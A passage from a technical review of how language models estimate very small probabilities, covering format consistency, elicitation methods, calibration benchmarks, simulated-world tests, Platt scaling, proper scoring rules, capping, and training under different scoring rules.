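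The rank correlation between two formats complements the spread by measuring whether the model puts events in the same order in both. It can be perfect even if every answer in one format is 100 times higher than in the other. It also depends heavily on which events the test includes. If their probabilities range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, almost any sensible model will rank them similarly in both formats, so the researcher should also calculate the correlation among events of similar likelihood.

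For events with known probabilities, a straight-line fit shows what kind of error each format produces:

reported log-odds = a + b × true log-odds

*Causal Support* (2021), a study of how people draw conclusions from charts, interprets the slope b as sensitivity and the intercept a as bias. A perfect forecaster has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The table shows what two imperfect lines would mean.

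| Slope | Intercept | Reported when the truth is 1% | Reported when the truth is 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.1% | 0.70% |

An intercept of 2.3 with a slope of 1 makes all the reported odds ten times too high. A slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 compresses the scale, turning a hundredfold difference in the true odds into a tenfold difference in the reported odds. At a true probability of 1%, the two errors produce almost the same reported probability. At 1 in 20,000, the reported probabilities differ by a factor of 14, so a test limited to events above 1% could easily miss the difference.

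The intercept is easy to misread. It describes the reported log-odds of an event whose true probability is 50%, which is far from the events of interest. The line with a slope of 0.5 has an intercept of 0 but overstates a 1-in-20,000 risk by a factor of 140. It helps to report the line's value at 1 in 20,000 as well. Another option is the version of the formula in *Dissecting Bayes*, which replaces the intercept with the probability p₀ at which the reported and true values agree:

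reported log-odds = b × true log-odds + (1 − b) × log-odds of p₀

When the slope is below 1, reported probabilities are too high below p₀ and too low above it. If the slope is 0.5 for percentages and 0.9 for logarithms, and p₀ is the same for both, the two formats will agree near p₀ and diverge steadily as events become rarer.

The relationship may not be a straight line. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes an account of human judgement in which people's internal log-odds have lower and upper limits. A model that never gives a percentage below 0.1% would show a similar pattern, with answers that follow the true probabilities for common events and then level off for rarer ones. The researcher should plot the answers before fitting a single line, which would obscure this pattern. Capping the answers before fitting the line, as Jhang did, would itself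 make them level off.

### Averaging across formats

Averaging inconsistent answers gives a single number, but the result depends greatly on the method. For the accident above, the arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is about 1 in 576. Their geometric mean, found by averaging their logarithms, is about 1 in 4,640. Averaging the X in "1 in X" gives about 1 in 35,000.

The answer of 0.5% makes up 96% of the sum used to calculate the arithmetic mean, so the other two formats hardly affect the result. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the answers is right and each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean makes more sense if the model has one underlying estimate and each format multiplies it by a random error. Averaging the values of X has no comparable justification and lets the lowest probability dominate.

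The geometric mean also depends on how zeros are handled. If the third answer had been 0% instead of a logarithm of −5, replacing the zero with one in a million would give a geometric mean of 1 in 10,000, while replacing it with one in a billion would give 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 577 in both cases. No average removes an error that all the formats share, or one that mostly pushes answers in the same direction.

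### Other ways to ask

Showing the model a fixed list of reference points might reduce the inconsistency in its answers. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, gave such a list to two cancer specialists who had to estimate the probabilities in a statistical model of oesophageal cancer. The specialists had struggled with a plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1, partly because they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. Asking how many of 100 similar patients would show a certain feature also failed, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands and they couldn't picture 100 such patients.

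A scale marked with both numbers and words worked much better, and the specialists estimated 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. The scale made the task faster and more comfortable, but this doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate. The marks could also mislead, since the researchers placed "improbable" at around 15% but the specialists tended to read it as 5% or less. A reference list for rare risks would need much smaller values, and it would work only if the model can correctly compare the new risk with those on the list.

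Pairwise comparison avoids asking for a number. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) showed models pairs of questions with the models' answers and asked which question they were more confident they had answered correctly. They turned these choices into scores using methods such as Elo, the chess rating system. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, the scores were better than direct ratings at identifying which answers to trust, by an average of 3.5% on the main measure.

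The resulting scores are relative and can't be read as probabilities, so to estimate a rare risk, the researcher would have to compare it with events whose probabilities are known. With nine reference events, one at each factor of ten from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, at most four well-chosen comparisons would place a new risk between two neighbours. If the prompt names the reference events without giving their probabilities, the result doesn't depend on any numerical format. But the method assumes that the model's choices reflect roughly how common the reference events are and follow a single order. Nobody seems to have tested the method on rare events.

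*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends breaking an event into steps, which keeps each number in a more familiar range. A serious accident might require a pump to fail, then the backup to fail, then the operators to miss the alarm. If the probabilities are 2%, 5% and 5%, each given that the previous steps have happened, their product is 1 in 20,000.

The method assumes that the steps cover every route to the event and that each estimate takes the earlier steps into account. If the same power cut can disable both pumps, using the backup's ordinary failure rate makes the result too low. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates is twice as high as it should be, the product is eight times as high as it should be. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, guessed that breaking extinction into steps would produce much lower estimates.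 Listing alternative routes can raise the estimate instead, because people often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole.

Evidence that decomposition helps models is mixed. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, four models from 2024 answered 100 forecasting questions. Telling the models to break the event down worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and telling them to start from the base rate improved it by 0.011, but neither change was statistically significant. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.03. The average forecast was around 45%, so the results provide little evidence about rare events.

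Jhang got a better result in a small pilot on Bayesian word problems. The average error fell from 10.9 to 6.4 percentage points when GPT-4o mini had to write down its starting probability, the effect of the evidence and its final estimate. But the problems supplied all the necessary numbers.

The LEAP system asks for the strength of each piece of evidence instead of a final forecast. As Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe it, the system first obtains a prior, the probability before considering the evidence. The prior comes from historical data where possible and otherwise from the model's background knowledge. The model then sees one piece of evidence at a time and chooses labels for how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table turns the labels into numbers, and a formula combines them. For questions where several options can be true, the simplest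 version is:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the evidence strengths

Strong support usually adds 1.735 to the natural log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 5.7. Starting from 1 in 20,000, one such piece of evidence raises the probability to about 1 in 3,500, and three raise it to about 1 in 111. This assumes the pieces are independent, so LEAP groups evidence from the same source and keeps one piece from each group.

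Asking GPT-5.4-mini to forecast from all the evidence at once gave a Brier score of 0.269 on 60 test tasks, and LEAP reduced this to 0.206. Part of this gain came from the prior. Giving the ordinary method the same prior and a similar amount of computation reduced its score to 0.250, while LEAP without a prior scored 0.281, worse than the ordinary method. In the main evaluation, LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and left the other two about the same or slightly worse.

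Chen and colleagues did not test rare events or compare formats, and the prior's influence on the result makes both harder. The prior depends on the numerical format, although the evidence labels don't. If a model gives a prior of 1% in percentages and 1 in 20,000 in the "1 in X" format, the same evidence multiplies both odds equally, so the final odds are still about 200 times apart. A prior of 50% would avoid this disagreement, but LEAP would then need a lot of evidence to reach a tiny probability. The experiments used at most six pieces of evidence per task. Six strong pieces against an event, each at the standard strength, would lower a 50% prior to about 1 in 33,000, and five would lower it only to about 1 in 5,800.

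## How accurate model forecasts are near zero

A model can give the same probability in every format and still be wrong, because comparing formats can only expose errors that differ between them. If the model has learned an exaggerated accident rate, or compares a reactor with the wrong group of reactors, the same mistake will appear in every format. Finding that mistake requires checking forecasts against outcomes, which is difficult for rare events because so few occur.

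### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose n independent events each have probability p and none of them happens. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the events have different probabilities, the bound applies to their average. If none of the events happened, showing that the average is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 resolved questions, and showing that it is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000. If one event happened, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing that the average is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 questions. Related questions provide less evidence, because 50 questions about one ceasefire may all depend on the same decision.

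Forecasts near zero are easier to catch when they are too low than when they are too high. If a model gives 0.1% to each of 300 independent events and two of them happen, the forecasts were probably too low, since the chance of two or more happening would be only about 4% if they were accurate. But if the true probability is 1 in 20,000, a forecast of 0.1% is 20 times too high, and it takes about 3,000 such forecasts with none of the events happening to show that they were too high.

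Current forecasting benchmarks are too small to test the accuracy of forecasts near zero. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots were almost as accurate, with an average head-to-head score of −1.25, where 0 means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Only 63 of the questions had yes/no answers. Even if all 63 had been about unlikely events and none had happened, the 3/n rule would only have shown that the events' average probability was below about 5%.

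*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 post in which the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Parity is measured as an average over all the questions, so a model could match superforecasters and still be wrong by a factor of 100 on the rarest events. The ForecastBench test set that Yuan and colleagues used has 1,587 questions, about half the number needed to test a probability of 1 in 1,000, even if every question had concerned a rare event. Neither Metaculus nor the institute appears to have published how many model forecasts fell below 5% or 1%, or how many of those events happened.

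### Bins that run from 0 to 10%

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, often 10 percentage points wide. In each bin, they compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

The lowest bin puts forecasts of 10% and 0.01% in one group, although they differ by a factor of 1,000. The table shows what happens if every event in the bin has a true probability of 1 in 10,000.

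| Stated probability | How many times too high | Expected gap in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 (correct) | 0 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 points |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 points |
| 5% | 500 | 4.99 points |

A gap of 0.99 points is excellent by current standards. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error of 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 points for the market's prices. A model whose forecasts were 100 times too high for every event in the table would have less than a quarter of GPT-5's error.

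Prophet Arena's best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right in the two extreme bins, 0–10% and 90–100%. The worst-calibrated model did much worse there, although the two were similar in the middle of the range. So events that o3 put below 10% seldom happened, but this doesn't show whether its forecasts of 1% or 0.1% were accurate.

The result may also partly reflect the judgment of traders on Kalshi, because the models saw current market prices along with the news. A model could give an unlikely event an accurate probability by staying close to the market price. Sport accounted for 76% of the events, and models that forecast matches accurately may not forecast accidents or epidemics as well.

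Prophet Arena may already have enough data for a better test of forecasts near 1 in 1,000. Its 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes/no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship, though markets within an event are often linked and so don't amount to 72,136 independent tests. Splitting the lowest bin by factors of ten would be an easy first step.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,417 questions, which the agents researched in a frozen collection of web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies of 0.005, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points. The calibration curves of the three most accurate agents sagged, as they do when events happen less often than forecast. The study gives no separate figures for the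 lowest probabilities.

Grok 4.20 had the best calibration score of the four main agents (0.003) but the worst Brier score. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's average chance of rain. For rare risks, a forecaster could likewise be perfectly calibrated by giving every reactor the industry's average accident rate, without being able to tell a dangerous reactor from a safe one.

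### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Lee and colleagues used simulations to make up for the shortage of outcomes. They ran cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity, and saved each one at two points. From each save, they replayed the following years 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster occurred in 12 of the 1,000 replays, they took its probability to be 1.2%. They then gave 24 models a written report on the city and asked for the probabilities of such events. They did the same with FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete.

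Their tail questions are those with a true probability above 0 and up to 5%.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, from lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant forecast of 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Every model overestimated the probability of rare events on average, by a factor of about 3 to 20 in Micropolis and 6 to 17 in FreeCiv. More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis. The constant forecast of 5% had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose it knowing that no tail question had a higher true probability. The base rate, which is the average probability of similar events in the other simulated worlds, did not rely on that knowledge, but it used replays that the models never saw.

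Some of the overestimation comes from how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose two cities look identical in the description the model sees, but one has a 1% risk of a disaster and the other a 9% risk. The best forecast for both is 5%. If the test then keeps only the first city because its risk is low, that forecast will look five times too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the replays start from the complete saved game, while the models see only a partial description. Their results therefore don't show how much of the error better judgement could remove.

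In FreeCiv, the models also forecast more likely events poorly. Among events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the average forecast rose only from 26% for those near 9% to 38% for those near 91%. On a set of 50 nearly certain events, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The models that did best on the tail questions tended to give low forecasts for everything, which made them less accurate elsewhere. The models' overestimates of rare events may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the game more than any special difficulty with small numbers.

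The number of questions in each prompt also affected the small probabilities. In a side experiment, eight models answered questions about five of the cities. Their forecasts on tail questions were too high by an average of 15.1 points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50. A list might lead a model to rate some events as much less likely than others, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

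Copying from the answer template explains part of the difference between single-question and two-question prompts. The template contained the sample numbers 0.65 and 0.03, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the single-question prompts but only 1.9% of the two-question prompts. Leaving out all answers of 0.65 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The experiment didn't compare percentages with odds, but it showed that a change unrelated to the event can shift forecasts of events whose true probabilities are known and small.

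These results cover true probabilities from 0.1% to 5%. The smallest nonzero estimate that 1,000 replays can give is 1 in 1,000. Lee and colleagues also raised any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it. They left 826 Micropolis questions out of the tail set because the event did not happen in any replay. By the 3/n rule, the probability of such an event is probably below 0.3%, but it could be 1 in 500, 1 in 20,000 or zero. The researchers also used low reasoning settings for the models where they could control them, so longer reasoning might give better forecasts.

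Extending the test to rarer events would probably take little computing time. Replaying ten years of a city takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so 100,000 replays from one save would take about three hours. A 1-in-20,000 event would occur about five times in those replays, which would give a rough estimate of its probability. Researchers could then ask models for that probability in percentages, odds and logarithms.

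### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100

Some models state certainty instead of giving small probabilities. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion; 75.4% did. The models answered with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.

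The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast assigns every trial an 84.2% chance of completion, the completion rate among older trials. The last column shows the scores after Platt scaling, the correction to log-odds described below.

| Forecaster | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 |
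| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| Base rate | 0.193 | – |

DeepSeek did worse than always predicting the base rate, but it still rated a completed trial higher than a stopped one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Its main problem was expressing moderate evidence as certainty, and Platt scaling corrected much of this.

DeepSeek's certainty was also unstable. Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials, and for 21% of those trials the model's answers switched between 0 and 100.

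Incorrect recall of trial results may have produced some of the extreme answers. When Fezzi showed the models a trial's design without its name or registry number, DeepSeek gave the correct registry number for 46% of the trials, so its training data evidently covered many of them. But its recall of results was unreliable, and 53% of the trials it recalled as stopped had been completed.

About a quarter of the trials stopped early, so this isn't a test of rare events. Fezzi came closer to one by rescoring the forecasts on a narrower set, in which the only stopped trials were those that ended because the treatment wasn't working. These made up 5.9% of the set. All four models did worse on it than a constant forecast, with Brier scores between 0.089 and 0.201 against the constant's 0.057. After Platt scaling, all four did better than the constant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models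 because the prompt asked about stopping for any reason. They would presumably have given fewer low chances of completion if it had asked only about failed treatments.

An answer of 0 also loses information that later correction can't restore. To avoid infinite log-odds, Fezzi replaced every forecast below 0.5% with 0.5% before applying Platt scaling. Every 0 then gets the same corrected value, whether the model would have output 1 in 300 or 1 in 3 million if the prompt had allowed it.

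### Epidemics and a different kind of tail

Merrill, Lee and Karger found in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) that more capable models sometimes make worse forecasts when the score includes the upper tail. This tail is a range of large outcomes, not a tiny stated probability, so the finding does not show how well models estimate the probability of rare risks. The models saw the early part of a series, such as weekly measles cases, and gave five percentiles for a later value. The highest was the 90th percentile, the number of cases that the outcome should exceed one time in ten. The model therefore supplied an outcome for a fixed probability of 10%, whereas in a question about a reactor accident it supplies the probability of a fixed outcome.

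More capable models tended to be less accurate on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention slowed them (the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62), but more accurate on series that grew linearly before crashing (+0.61). Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models detect exponential growth and extend it too far, so the upper percentiles of their forecasts are well above the outcome when the epidemic recedes.

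A similar reversal appeared in 1,339 seasonal measles series from US states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Brier scores for a single threshold showed no decline, and influenza forecasts showed no reversal. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease nearly removed the effect for measles at 20 weeks, changing the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

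It is less clear whether the models' upper percentiles are usually too high or too low. Using the same measles data, Lee and colleagues found that outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the predicted 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time, so those predictions were mostly too low. Both findings could be true if a few enormous overestimates dominate the more capable models' average error. But neither covers probabilities below 10%, and a model with an accurate 90th percentile could still be badly wrong about a 1-in-20,000 outbreak.

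### Whether Platt scaling helps

Platt scaling corrects a model's log-odds with a straight line, which has a slope a and a shift b:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

A slope above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%. Researchers usually choose a and b to give the best score on questions whose outcomes they already know.

The evidence that correction helps is strongest when the correction is fitted to the same model and the same kind of question. All four models in the cancer study improved. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* fitted a separate line for each model in each scientific field, which lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training. The score fell by at most 0.007 for three models with that training, presumably because their forecasts needed less correction.

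*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, compared several corrections and got the best Brier score from Platt scaling, which moved the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Most of the gain came from forecasts in the middle of the range. Forecasts that were already confident and correct had little room to improve.

Other results are less favourable. When Yuan and colleagues applied a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) to GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench, the Brier score worsened by 1.68% and the forecasts became less coherent. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), the best fit on one dataset had a slope of 0.562, which shrinks the log-odds, and the fit on a second dataset was substantially different. A line fitted to one dataset still improved forecasts on the other, but less than a rule designed to correct the system's overconfidence that events would happen.

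The right correction can also vary within a benchmark. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model tended to be overconfident on ForecastBench questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics. The paper therefore tests a version of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each source.

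The disagreement matters most near zero. The table applies two of the published corrections to the same forecasts.

| Stated probability | Slope √3, no shift | Slope 0.562, shift of −0.508 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 27% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.035% | 4.4% |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 1 in 28 million | 0.23% |

The two corrections give fairly similar answers at 30%, but their answers differ by a factor of about 125 at 1% and about 65,000 at 1 in 20,000. A small error in the slope also has a larger effect as forecasts approach zero. Raising the slope by 0.1 lowers the odds by about 8% for a forecast of 30%, but divides them by 2.7 for a forecast of 1 in 20,000.

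None of these studies fitted Platt scaling to events anywhere near as rare as 1 in 20,000. Using their corrections at that level assumes that a line fitted mostly to common events still holds for events several factors of ten rarer. That assumption would fail for a model that never forecasts below 1%, or that answers 0 whenever an event seems unlikely. Checking the assumption against real events would again take tens of thousands of outcomes. Simulated worlds could supply them, but a correction fitted to disasters in a computer game might not work for reactor accidents.

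## How scoring rules treat very small probabilities

Common scores treat errors near zero very differently, so the choice of score determines which errors a correction such as Platt scaling removes. The choice also matters when researchers rank models on a benchmark or train a model to forecast.

### The Brier and log scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the two most common rules are:

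Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. The log score is never above 0, and higher scores are better. Reversing its sign gives the log loss, which is easier to compare with the Brier score.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how a plausible rule can fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who honestly gives a 17% chance of rolling a six will average 0.72, while someone who says 5% will average 0.80. The best forecast is 0%, as it is for any event with a probability below 50%.

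The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. For the log loss, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is:

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q.

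Some scoring rules used in practice are improper. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that this is generally true of the parimutuel gambling score, which treats competing earthquake forecasts as bets against one another. The direction of its bias depends on which forecasts are included.

### A hundredfold error in each direction

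Suppose an accident has a true probability of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster says 1%, which is 100 times too high, and another says 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low. The table compares their scores with those of a forecaster who gives the true probability.

| Stated probability | Brier, no accident | Brier, accident | Log loss, no accident | Log loss, accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01005 | 4.6 |
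| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

On average, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score 0.000098 worse than a forecast of the true probability, and a forecast of 1 in a million gets a score 0.0000000098 worse. Their log losses are worse by 0.0095 and 0.00036 respectively. Both rules therefore penalize the overestimate more, by a factor of 10,000 for the Brier score and about 26 for the log score.

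The log score, known for punishing overconfidence, does so only when the accident happens, which is rare. Over 10,000 such forecasts with one accident, the forecaster who says 1% loses about 0.00995 more than the accurate forecaster on each of the 9,999 uneventful questions, or 99.5 in total, and regains only 4.6 on the accident. The forecaster who says 1 in a million loses 4.6 more than the accurate forecaster on the accident and regains about 1 on all the other questions combined.

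Expected log loss grows roughly in proportion to the error for an overestimate, but only with the logarithm of the error for an underestimate. A forecast would have to be below 1 in 10⁴⁵ to have as high an expected log loss as the 1% forecast. The expected loss is infinite only if the forecast is exactly zero.

The Brier score hardly penalises a forecast of zero. Serafini and colleagues point out that, for any event with a probability below 50%, zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the accident example, declaring the accident impossible scores better on average than giving it a probability of 0.021%.

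Rare events also contribute very little to an average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the others averages 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, and so appears better. For events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, perfect foresight would improve the Brier score by only 0.0001 per question.

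*The problem with the Brier score* recommends that meteorologists replace the Brier score with scores based on the likelihood, which is the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. The log score is one of these. Metaculus likewise chose log scores, because they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and many of the events it most wants to forecast have probabilities in those ranges.

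Whether the log score penalises overestimates or underestimates more depends on whether the errors are compared in percentage points or as factors. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that if two forecasts miss by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions, the more uncertain one gets the better expected log score. For an event with a true probability of 5%, forecasts of 1% and 9% both miss by 4 points. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but the 1% forecast adds about 3.6 times as much expected log loss. The 1% forecast is also too low by a factor of five, while the 9% forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.8. If both were wrong by the same factor, the overestimate would have the larger expected log loss.

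### Where each rule puts its weight

Many other proper rules exist, and a single formula covers all the smooth ones. As Parulekar and Liu explain, the expected cost of reporting p when the true probability is q is:

expected cost = ∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

Here w(t) is a nonnegative weight. The formula adds up the error at every probability t between the truth and the forecast, and w(t) determines how much each t counts. A constant weight gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which rises steeply near 0 and 1, gives the log score.

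Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, also used the spherical score and two members of the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family has weights proportional to:

t^(a−1) × (1 − t)^(b−1)

The values of a and b determine which probabilities get the most weight. Beta(8,8) puts the most weight at 50%, and Beta(2,8) at 12.5%. The table applies four rules to the accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

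| Rule | Expected cost of saying 1% | Expected cost of saying 1 in a million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0095 | 0.00036 | 26 |
| Brier | 0.000098 | 0.0000000098 | 10,000 |
| Spherical | 0.000050 | 0.0000000049 | About 10,000 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.000022 | 0.000000000012 | About 1.9 million |

The penalties in different rows are on different scales, so only the ratios are comparable. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, but its weight falls to zero as the probability approaches zero, so it is even less sensitive than the Brier score to underestimating the probability of a very rare event. Beta(8,8) penalises even a forecast of 1% by less than 10⁻¹⁴.

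Someone who will evacuate a building if the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 needs to know whether it does. A scoring rule with most of its weight near 1 in 1,000 would suit this person better than any of the four in the table.

### Why the best forecaster can lose

Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best score on average, but a worse forecast can score better on a particular set of questions. If a benchmark contains 1,000 independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who says 1 in a million scores better than one who gives the true probability, under every rule in the table, and one who always says zero scores better still.

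Serafini and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores, and preferring neither forecaster if the data cannot separate them. This is harder for very rare events, because a sample in which the event never happened does not directly show how much the scores would change if it did.

Leaderboards make the problem worse by rewarding whoever comes first. Paleka and colleagues argue that the forecaster most likely to win a contest is often one who takes risks rather than one who reports honest probabilities. They give the example of forecasters who bet on a single election result that affects many questions. For very rare events, the equivalent bet is to answer zero every time.

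### Capping

Capping replaces any forecast beyond a limit with that limit. If the records and forecasts are both accurate, capping can only worsen the expected score, but neither is always accurate.

If a dataset records 1% of outcomes the wrong way round, an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will appear in the records about 1.01% of the time, almost always by mistake. A forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected log loss of 0.093, while one who never goes below 1% has an expected log loss of 0.056. For an event this rare, a 1% minimum improves the expected score once the error rate exceeds about 0.2%.

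Paleka and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is wrong. The best cap for the log score is then:

2η / (1 + 2η)

This is about 2% when 1% of outcomes are wrong, and about 9% when 5% are. They cite error rates in that range for questions that an automated search system resolved. The average benefit in their model is small because few of its events have extreme probabilities. At an error rate of 1%, the best cap lowers the log loss by only 0.0002, from about 0.51.

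The capped forecast predicts the dataset's records better, but the probability of the accident is still 1 in 10,000. A model trained on such records could learn to overstate rare risks because of clerical errors.

Capping also protects against a forecaster's own mistakes. Metaculus notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecast is right but worsens it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The same applies to moving from 1% to 0.1%. A bot that misreads one question and confidently gives the wrong answer can lose what the extra confidence gained it on about 250 correct ones.

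The evidence that capping helps in practice has weakened. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* received responses from 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, those who capped their bots' forecasts tended to score higher (correlation 0.48). Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found almost no such relationship across 41 bots in the spring 2026 tournament (correlation −0.03). Bots whose code pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to do worse (correlation −0.30), but this result was not statistically significant.

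The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first correlation covers only prize winners. Developers also chose whether to respond, and the responses in *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covered only 48 of the tournament's 180 bots. Neither survey compared bots that differed only in the cap.

Capping forecasts removes all differences below the limit, including the disagreements between formats that a consistency test is meant to find. Researchers who cap forecasts for scoring should therefore also keep the original answers.

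### One model trained under five rules

All proper rules have the same best answer. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule still matters when training a model. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately with the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) scores, using 7,076 yes/no questions based on news events, and kept another 965 questions for testing. About 28% of the test events happened.

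For each training question, the model received news from before a cutoff date and produced eight answers, each with its own reasoning and a final probability. The scoring rule set the reward for each answer. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. The researchers changed only the scoring rule, keeping the questions, the number of training steps and the other settings the same.

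The table shows the results on the test questions. Calibration error is the expected calibration error over ten bins, and the ranking score is the chance that the forecast was higher for an event that happened than for one that didn't.

| Training rule | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
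| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training improved the Brier score under every rule. Beta(8,8), which puts the least weight on extreme probabilities, helped least and improved calibration only slightly. The other four rules produced similar overall accuracy.

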